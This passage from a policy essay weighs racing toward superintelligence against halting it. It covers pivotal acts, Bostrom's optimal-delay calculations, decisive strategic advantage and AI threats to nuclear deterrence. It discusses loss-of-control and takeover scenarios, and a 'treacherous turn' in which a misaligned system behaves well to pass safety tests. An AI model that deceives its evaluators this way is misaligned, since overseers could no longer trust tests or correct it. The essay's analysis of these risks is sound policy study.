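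The lead improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead, meaning that its follower needs 12 months at its present speed to reach the same level. If the leader stops for six months to do safety work, it still has a six-month lead. If it continues at full speed, it keeps all 12 months, but its system is no safer than it would have been in a close race. The leader could also slow to half speed, which would use up the lead over two years.

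But the follower may speed up, perhaps because it has more chips or learns what works from the leader's products. Suppose it starts 12 months behind and the leader pauses for six. If it works 1.5 times as fast during the pause, it makes nine months of progress at its old speed, which leaves it two months behind at its new speed. If it works twice as fast, it catches up just as the pause ends. Theft could close the gap even faster. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call, which is why he considers better security at the labs so urgent. Without better security, a developer could plan a pause around a 12-month lead it no longer has.

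Anthropic once used a lead of this kind to delay a release. According to *Core views*, it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research rather than releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun releasing Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The delay therefore lasted only as long as the lead did. Anthropic also delayed only the release, which is easier than stopping development.

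The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July turns the idea into a commitment. The commitment applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as significant, and it decides for itself whether it still has that lead.

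Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic says that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections could set the pace. Anthropic still firmly promises to delay without waiting for competitors to meet similar standards, but only if it is clearly ahead. In other circumstances, it says it would strongly consider pausing.

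A leader also has to believe it is ahead before it will use its lead to work on safety. In the Axios interview, Kuiken said Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. That is prudent advice for intelligence agencies, but a government that always assumes its rival is closer than it looks will never think it has months to spare. The promise of great power for the winner makes this worse, because the more decisive a short lead seems, the more dangerous it is to give up any of it. Those who most fear losing are therefore the least likely to use their lead for safety.

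Aschenbrenner would also use the lead to make peace. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. But this deal has the same commitment problem that Goldstein found between humans and AIs, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise without fear of punishment. The promise would be more believable while China could still retaliate, but at that stage China might still hope to win.

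### Pivotal acts

Even if the leading developer used its lead to make its own system safe, a less careful one could still build a dangerous system a year later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk from superintelligence, argues that the first group with an aligned AI would have to use it to prevent this, a step he calls a pivotal act. His usual example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he offers it to show the scale of what is needed rather than as a plan.

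Yudkowsky expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone by default. On that view, one careless developer is enough to cause disaster, however careful the others are. He does not expect the situation to become safe unless somebody acts deliberately, such as by using an AI to disable every rival project. That AI must be powerful enough to succeed, but ideally no more powerful than that, because stronger systems are harder to align. It must also do what its operators want and nothing else, since an AI with that much power could do enormous damage if its goals were slightly wrong. Yudkowsky does not think anyone is close to meeting this standard, and he has called for a worldwide halt.

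The term has a deliberately strict meaning. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains that people are tempted to stretch it to cover any useful achievement. For instance, a machine that could tell whether a mathematical statement was provable would advance mathematics, but it would be one of many contributions to a better world and would not by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

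The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) against the idea that the best way to reduce the risk is for one aligned team to shut down all other AGI projects by force, even if it does so nonviolently. His main concern is that a company planning such an act gives every other developer a reason to fear it, and they may respond by racing harder or trying to stop it first. The plan could then make a dangerous AI more likely even if nobody ever carried it out.

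One commenter replied that acting alone might be difficult, but that Critch had not shown it to be harder than getting all the major governments to act together effectively. Critch answered that this ignored the effects of intending to act alone, because "the act can't come out of a vacuum". A project has to recruit staff, raise money and build the system, and other institutions will notice.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed changing humanity's course through many acts by many people and institutions. This would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. One of his examples was an "AI immune system" to protect the world from dangerous AI. According to a commenter's paraphrase in the discussion of Critch's post, Yudkowsky objected that this would also require steps far outside what the public and governments now accept. Others who defended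 pivotal acts thought Critch relied too much on general rules, such as the rule that heroic interventions rarely work, because people following such rules wouldn't notice if this case were the exception.

Critch's objection is strongest against a private company, which would be planning to overpower its competitors without public authority to do so. It also applies to Aschenbrenner's proposal, because a state that openly seeks an overwhelming lead frightens its rivals too. Yudkowsky also has a point, because many institutions acting together would still need a way to stop a developer that refused to cooperate. Governments might do this with inspections and chip controls, without first building a superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner considers such a safety treaty "fanciful".

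## Why do others want to halt, and when should a halt come?

If nobody can control a superintelligence, nobody wins the race to build it. In the earlier example, a win was worth 100 for the better builder and 40 for the worse one if the winner kept control. With a 95% chance of losing control, those wins are worth 5 and 2 on average. Racing to make sure the better builder wins then gains at most 3, and a halt is better than either win if it is worth more than 5. People who see the odds this way conclude that halting is the only useful first move.

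### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky makes the argument most bluntly with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that bring them into conflict with people, and that people would lose.

Advocates of a halt start from how developers make AI. In gradient descent, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its output. A review in India's World explains that engineers tune trillions of these numbers until the outputs are useful, but nobody understands what happens inside. Training rewards good behaviour, but a system with the wrong goal can also behave well in training, as the coin experiment showed. A superintelligence whose goal was slightly off would have far more ways to pursue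 it, many of them using resources that people need. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) therefore describes the book as arguing that loss of control is the default outcome, requiring no special accident or malicious user.

The two authors want an immediate halt. According to Bostrom, they propose a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence have worked on the problem.

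Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. Few researchers dispute that developers cannot read a model's goals from its numbers. The laboratory evidence that training can instil the wrong goal comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. The most contested step is the last one, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain. But people could survive and still be unable to correct or stop the AI, so his doubt weakens the claim in the book's title more than the case for a halt.

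### The Statement on Superintelligence

A much larger group has endorsed a halt without claiming that everyone would otherwise die. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should end only when there is a wide consensus among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is also "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

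One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in a 2023 open letter. The ban is still conditional, but the statement does not define consensus or specify who would judge it or how much risk would count as safe. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says he signed because the risk should be very low, though not zero, before anyone builds superintelligence. The statement also does not specify which work must stop first. A ban on developing superintelligence could permit ordinary AI research up to the last training run before it, but it is unclear whether anyone could identify that run.

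Three days before releasing the statement, the institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the poll, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. But a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway, according to the institute's full report.

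A pollster campaigning for a ban is not an ideal source on support for one, but later polls also found widespread worry. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, but Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports clear support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Many people probably have no settled view on a halt and answer according to the options the question gives them.

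### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues answered questions about AI's future. Random groups received different wordings, since wording can change the answers. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very high estimates, which pulled the mean well above the median.

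Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if machines came to outperform people at every task. These views are compatible, and nearly half of the optimists saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

These figures do not measure the control premise directly. Someone could put the overall risk at 5% and still believe that a superintelligence built today would be uncontrollable, perhaps because they expect it to arrive late or researchers to solve alignment first. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. The answers are also three years old. Specialists in AI safety give higher numbers. At a summit in February 2026, 59 of them gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment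 before 2100. But a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think such risks are remote are unlikely to attend a summit about them.

Some people at the leading laboratories openly acknowledge the limits of their methods. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. In the same week, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Both men are well placed to know what methods exist, though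 neither proved that control is impossible.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the risk seriously but distrusts arguments that make disaster look inevitable. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, quotes an essay in which Amodei says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about them turn out to be wrong. Amodei is sceptical of predictions from first principles because the way models generalise from training has repeatedly surprised their makers. Häggström replies that Amodei should give readers concrete reasons to think the predictions will fail in humanity's favour. Amodei's point counts equally against near-certainty of doom and confidence in control, since it is hard to vouch for a system that keeps surprising its makers.

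A more constructive argument is that researchers will not have to solve the problem in advance. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because people could then examine the system, test how it fails and use its abilities to speed up the work. Optimists can add that current models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing and usually do what their developers intend. Both points are reasons to expect better methods, but neither is a method that would work on a superintelligence, so they support further research more clearly than building before that research succeeds.

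### When delay lowers the risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* separates two kinds of danger that bear on how long people should wait if control might become possible later. A state risk grows the longer people stay in some condition. Each year without a defence against asteroids, for example, brings another chance of being hit. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends once the transition is complete. Making the transition faster doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

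Building superintelligence is a step risk. Waiting gives people time to make the step safer, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to state risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose that building it today would carry a 20% risk of human extinction, and that success would remove every other extinction risk. The table gives the total risk of extinction under three sets of invented assumptions.

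| Wait before building | Other risks 0.2% a year; step risk falls 10% a year | Other risks 2% a year; step risk falls 10% a year | Other risks 0.2% a year; step risk never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 years | 8.8% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| 30 years | 6.6% | 45.9% | 24.7% |
| 50 years | 9.6% | 63.6% | 27.6% |

With low background risk and steady safety progress, the best wait is about 22 years, which lowers the total risk to about 6%. By then the step risk is only about 2%, so safety work can remove little more of it while the other dangers keep accumulating. With background risk ten times as high, waiting two years lowers the total risk very slightly, but waiting ten raises it. If safety research makes no progress, any delay raises the total risk. In each case, it is worth waiting as long as another year of safety work improves the odds of surviving the step by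 more than that year's other dangers reduce the odds of reaching it.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied this trade-off and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore lead such a developer to launch sooner, so Binder warns that spreading them may not always reduce the danger.

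### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper does a similar calculation for individuals instead of humanity as a whole, which makes ageing and disease the main state risk. It assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, equivalent to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. A failed one would kill everyone immediately.

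If the only choice is to launch now or never, and the risk of failure is *x*, launching gives more expected years of life when 1,400(1 − *x*) is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

But people can launch superintelligence later, when safety work has reduced the risk. Bostrom calculates the wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life.

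| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. When progress is very fast, a short wait achieves most of what a long one would, and when there is hardly any progress, waiting brings little benefit while people die.

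Under his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch threshold is almost 19%. For someone facing a 20% risk, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But that person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing an 80% chance of a very long life, which is a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best wait in the model is only eight months.

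With the same 20% risk and 10% progress, the calculation for humanity's survival gives a wait of about 22 years. The arithmetic is almost identical, but the yearly loss from waiting is 2.5% for an individual and only 0.2% for humanity in the example. Much of the disagreement about timing is about which of those two numbers matters.

The optimal delay also depends heavily on other assumptions, including value judgements. If today's risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching now is best in the basic model. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching now is best again. If people are then moderately averse to gambling with their lives, the best wait is 4.4 years.

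### Pausing early or late

Bostrom describes the plan to hurry to AGI and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for it rests on the safety windfall, the faster safety progress that comes once AGI exists. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next full year, after which progress slows again. Pausing for those 1.3 years removes almost half the remaining risk, whereas 1.3 years of safety research before AGI removes about 6%.

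The best pause in this scenario is about nine months if today's risk is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If the decision-maker could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice in the model at either level of risk would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

The windfall is the weak point, because Bostrom assumes those rates of progress and no one has measured them. His own treacherous turn is a reason to doubt them, since a dangerous system might behave well because people were examining it. One version of the model includes safety tests and assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so very dangerous systems fail most of the time. That would not hold for a system that recognised the test and behaved well in order to pass, and researchers could come out of the pause more confident without having reduced the risk.

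A late pause also requires someone to stop at the right moment, which would be easy to miss in an intelligence explosion. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on precautions. Such a pause would be short, because he puts current leads at a few months. Whether states would agree to a longer one is a separate problem.

An early halt avoids this timing problem, but safety research would be less productive because it would be done on weaker systems. Bostrom lists other risks. People might decide the halt had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful developers, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Computing power and algorithms could also keep improving during the halt, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended.

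Whether to halt early or late depends mainly on how much warning people expect. Those who expect gradual progress towards superintelligence, and tests that work, can reasonably wait for better systems to study, while those who expect a sudden jump or deceptive systems should want to halt sooner and accept slower research. Even a late halt requires preparing the means to stop in advance.

### Replies to Bostrom

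Much of the criticism concerns whose interests the model counts. It leaves out future generations, so human extinction counts as bad only because people now alive would lose years of life. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

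Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible position. A commenter who sided with him argued that most people do care mainly about those now living, citing falling birth rates and the weak response to climate change. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. The critic's point seems right, and it limits what the paper can show. Bostrom himself says the analysis does not imply any particular policy.

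Häggström's objection is partly about consent. He thinks the average person would not accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom told another critic that in the comparison with surgery the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysis can inform it. But unlike a patient offered an operation, nobody could refuse a superintelligence that somebody else launched, so the comparison works only if people have some way to decide together. The public buy-in condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is one attempt to provide this.

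Other critics think the model omits important outcomes. A superintelligence might obey a few powerful people who kept everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that such progress would justify waiting longer. He tests a case in which AGI is already available and death rates have fallen to the level superintelligence would have achieved. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. With an initial risk of 80%, it grows from 6.3 years to 18 years.

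### What a halt would cost

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. A halt would mean death for those whom superintelligence would have saved in time. They are fewer than the total, because even excellent treatments take time to test and distribute. A ban on superintelligence alone could also let medical researchers use less capable AI. Still, the loss could be enormous, and it would affect some people more than others. As Bostrom points out, people who are old or ill have the least time to wait, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a gamble.

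A halt would also prolong exposure to other catastrophes that a superintelligence might help prevent, including some that come from AI itself. If existing systems already help people make biological weapons, a halt would leave that danger in place and delay any defences that better AI might have offered. The second column of the extinction table shows this case, where a high background risk makes a long delay worse than building at once.

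Finally, the halt might never end. A global prohibition would leave no place where development could continue, and the authority enforcing it might become oppressive. Bostrom adds that decision-makers who are neither very old nor very sick may sensibly prefer to wait a few decades, and that their successors may then be in the same position and also choose to wait.

Suppose, using his own assumptions, that the risk today is 50% and a ten-year halt would cut it to about 17%. Launching immediately gives people now alive 700 expected years each, and launching after the halt gives them about 909. A permanent halt gives them 40. The halt is therefore better for them if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 24%. Anyone who also values future generations should tolerate a higher chance, because later generations might lift even a long-standing ban but could not undo extinction.

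An expiry date would make a permanent ban less likely, but it might also let development resume before anyone had learned to control a superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* relies on conditions, including expert consensus, instead of a date. That avoids resuming too early, but the prohibition would be permanent if experts never reached a consensus.

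## Would the first developer gain a decisive lead over rivals?

Most arguments for racing assume that the first developer of superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines this as enough of a lead "to achieve complete world domination".

### The length of the takeoff

According to Bostrom, whether the first developer gains a decisive lead depends on how long the takeoff (the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at once, and none will be far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

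Suppose AI becomes 1,000 times more capable during the takeoff, growing by a constant percentage each month, and then levels off. A follower takes the same path six months behind the leader.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's greatest advantage over the follower |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 5.6 times |
| 1 year | 32 times |
| 3 months | 1,000 times |

A six-month lead is a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff, so the follower is never far behind. In a three-month takeoff, the leader finishes three months before the follower starts and keeps its full advantage until then. Nobody can measure capability on a scale like this or say what multiple would be decisive. Even in the last row, the follower eventually catches up, so a leader that wanted to stay ahead would have to use its advantage quickly.

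In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that advocates of racing imagine some level of AI that dominates every level below it, even the one just below. They find it at least as plausible that dominance requires a wide gap in capability. On that view, AI at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

### Turning a lead in AI into power

An intelligence explosion is the most direct way for a short lead to become a wide one, because the leader's AI would start improving itself before anyone else's could. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that the lead would last. Returns to research usually diminish, and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit progress. Rivals would then catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept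 that the lead could be large if better algorithms keep making it easier to find still better ones. They add that pulling ahead this quickly would also leave less time to make sure the AI stays under control.

The leader might also outgrow its rivals. If AI made one economy grow by 30% a year while another grew by 3%, the first would gain a tenfold advantage in a decade without attacking anyone. That would give it enormous influence, but perhaps not the power to make rivals obey. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet have little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. A tenfold advantage would also take years to build, and the technology could spread in that time.

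Cyber operations could work much faster. The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers them the area where AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. A leader could use them to steal a rival's research or disable its military networks. Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. That record comes mostly from human hackers, so it is weak evidence about what superhuman ones could do. Air gaps, which physically disconnect critical systems from outside networks, are a firmer limit. Rivals are also gaining these abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which a Chinese model that anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

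Of the possible routes to a decisive lead, new weapons most resemble earlier arms races. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine a country setting millions of AI scientists to work on hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and self-piloting drones. But these designs still have to be built. Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Meanwhile, opponents adapt. Weisiger observes that both armies in Ukraine have answered better drones with jamming and simple netting. The coalition that beat Iraq in 1991 had already built its advanced weapons in quantity, whereas a leader in AI might have only the designs when its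 rivals began to respond. The comparison with 1991 works better under another assumption about speed, that robots can build factories very quickly.

### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

The first developer could not dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival unless its AI took away the rival's secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on that ability. Even a state with far better conventional weapons has reason not to invade a country that can destroy its cities. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win despite being weaker.

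Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to do this. An attacker could destroy the weapons before their owner fires them, cut the command networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. None of these is likely to work perfectly alone, so an attacker would probably need to do all three within minutes or hours. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, its chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. To have a 95% chance, it would need a success rate of 99.95% against each weapon. Missile defences would have to stop whatever survived.

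Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Defenders could reply with jamming, or with underwater speakers that play recordings of submarines. One missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that countries could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal if submarines became easy to find in the oceans.

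AI is better suited to finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, because this largely involves recognising patterns in huge numbers of images. It could also reduce the area an attacker had to bomb by narrowing the search. But defenders don't need advanced AI to make the search harder. Lalwani notes that they can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks and move launchers at night or under cloud.

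Missile defences would have less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and tell them apart from decoys. AI could help with the tracking, but new interceptors would take years to build and cost much more than decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country or sent into a port on an underwater drone.

The command networks are harder to judge, because outsiders know little about their weaknesses. An AI-assisted cyberattack might delay the order to retaliate long enough for other weapons to hit their targets. But the American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to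 trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

Each detector might work in trials, but nobody could rehearse such an attack on the real targets, so the attacker would learn whether everything worked together only by starting a nuclear war. Fearon also argues that some limits would apply to any intelligence. For instance, if a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't know the result in advance. He concludes that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable unless it could control the minds of leaders or the people around them. That exception matters more for superintelligence than for weaker systems because superintelligence would be more persuasive.

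These arguments are strong against the claim that a strike could be guaranteed to succeed, but a state might not require a guarantee. Winter-Levy explains that American policy has long aimed to limit damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Under that policy, AI that could destroy most of an enemy's weapons could make threats more believable without making anyone safe. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could undermine mutual vulnerability.

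The countermeasures also take time. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than other states adapt. He says the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and 1980s because the Soviet Union was slow to respond, though it was never good enough for a disarming strike. A very fast takeoff could give the leader a greater opportunity before rivals adapt. Rivals would easily notice some advances, such as filling the sea with sensors or building a continental missile shield. But software that finds launchers in images the leader already collects could improve sharply without rivals knowing.

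Goldstein and Salib are less sure than Fearon that nuclear arsenals would survive, and they worry about what states would do to protect them. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might let more officers launch weapons, or build a system that fires automatically. A weaker state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Each measure would make deterrence harder to defeat and accidental war more likely.

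They also think losing the AI race would be damaging even if deterrence held. Nuclear threats are believable when a country's survival is in danger, but much less so in a distant dispute. If China won the race, the United States could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Countries without nuclear weapons or a committed nuclear ally would be more exposed. The leading country could therefore gain a great deal without approaching Bostrom's standard of world domination.

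### How long do leads last?

Current leads are short. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and the best closed models are American, so the gap between them roughly measures America's lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first matched each open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

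Those figures grow by one day each day until a better open model appears. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. But Moonshot had launched the model on 24 October, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, so it publicly reached that level about 53 days after Anthropic did.

The gap is wider in some areas. In cybersecurity, Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI that compared models before Kimi's weights were out. Britain's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions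 are public and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

The leading American companies are even closer to one another than the United States and China are, and none has had much of a lead over the others. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's general index, with Google close behind.

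These comparisons all use publicly available models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Anthropic did in 2022, when it withheld the first Claude. A Chinese company may also have a better model than any it has released. An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a company, and its first results might never appear on a public index. A lag in months also doesn't show how much more capable the leader is. If progress speeds up, a follower can stay three months behind while the gap in ability grows, as it does further down the takeoff table.

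Computing power is less evenly spread than benchmark scores. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. If a takeoff depended on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers at once, that difference could matter more than a benchmark lead of a few months.

### Copying the leader

Followers keep up partly by learning from the leader. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors could learn from the release alone that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. They conclude that racing ahead can help rivals advance. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have been much harder to copy. Leads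 in these technologies have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical skill as well as ideas.

Developers and commentators disagree about how much of the catching up comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot credits the gains in its Kimi K3 model to its own architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and treats this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to it. This is a fair answer to that extreme claim, but the new defences may not have stopped all distillation, and a model can benefit from both copying and original work.

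How long a future lead could last depends partly on how followers catch up. A leader could hold back followers that rely heavily on distillation by keeping its best model private, but this would do less to slow those that rely mostly on their own research. Followers might also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

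### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts in a broader argument that racing is in no country's self-interest. They grant the usual premises of the case for racing, including that someone else is racing or will, and then revise the payoffs in two steps.

| Outcome for one side | Case for racing | With greater risks | With a smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
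| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

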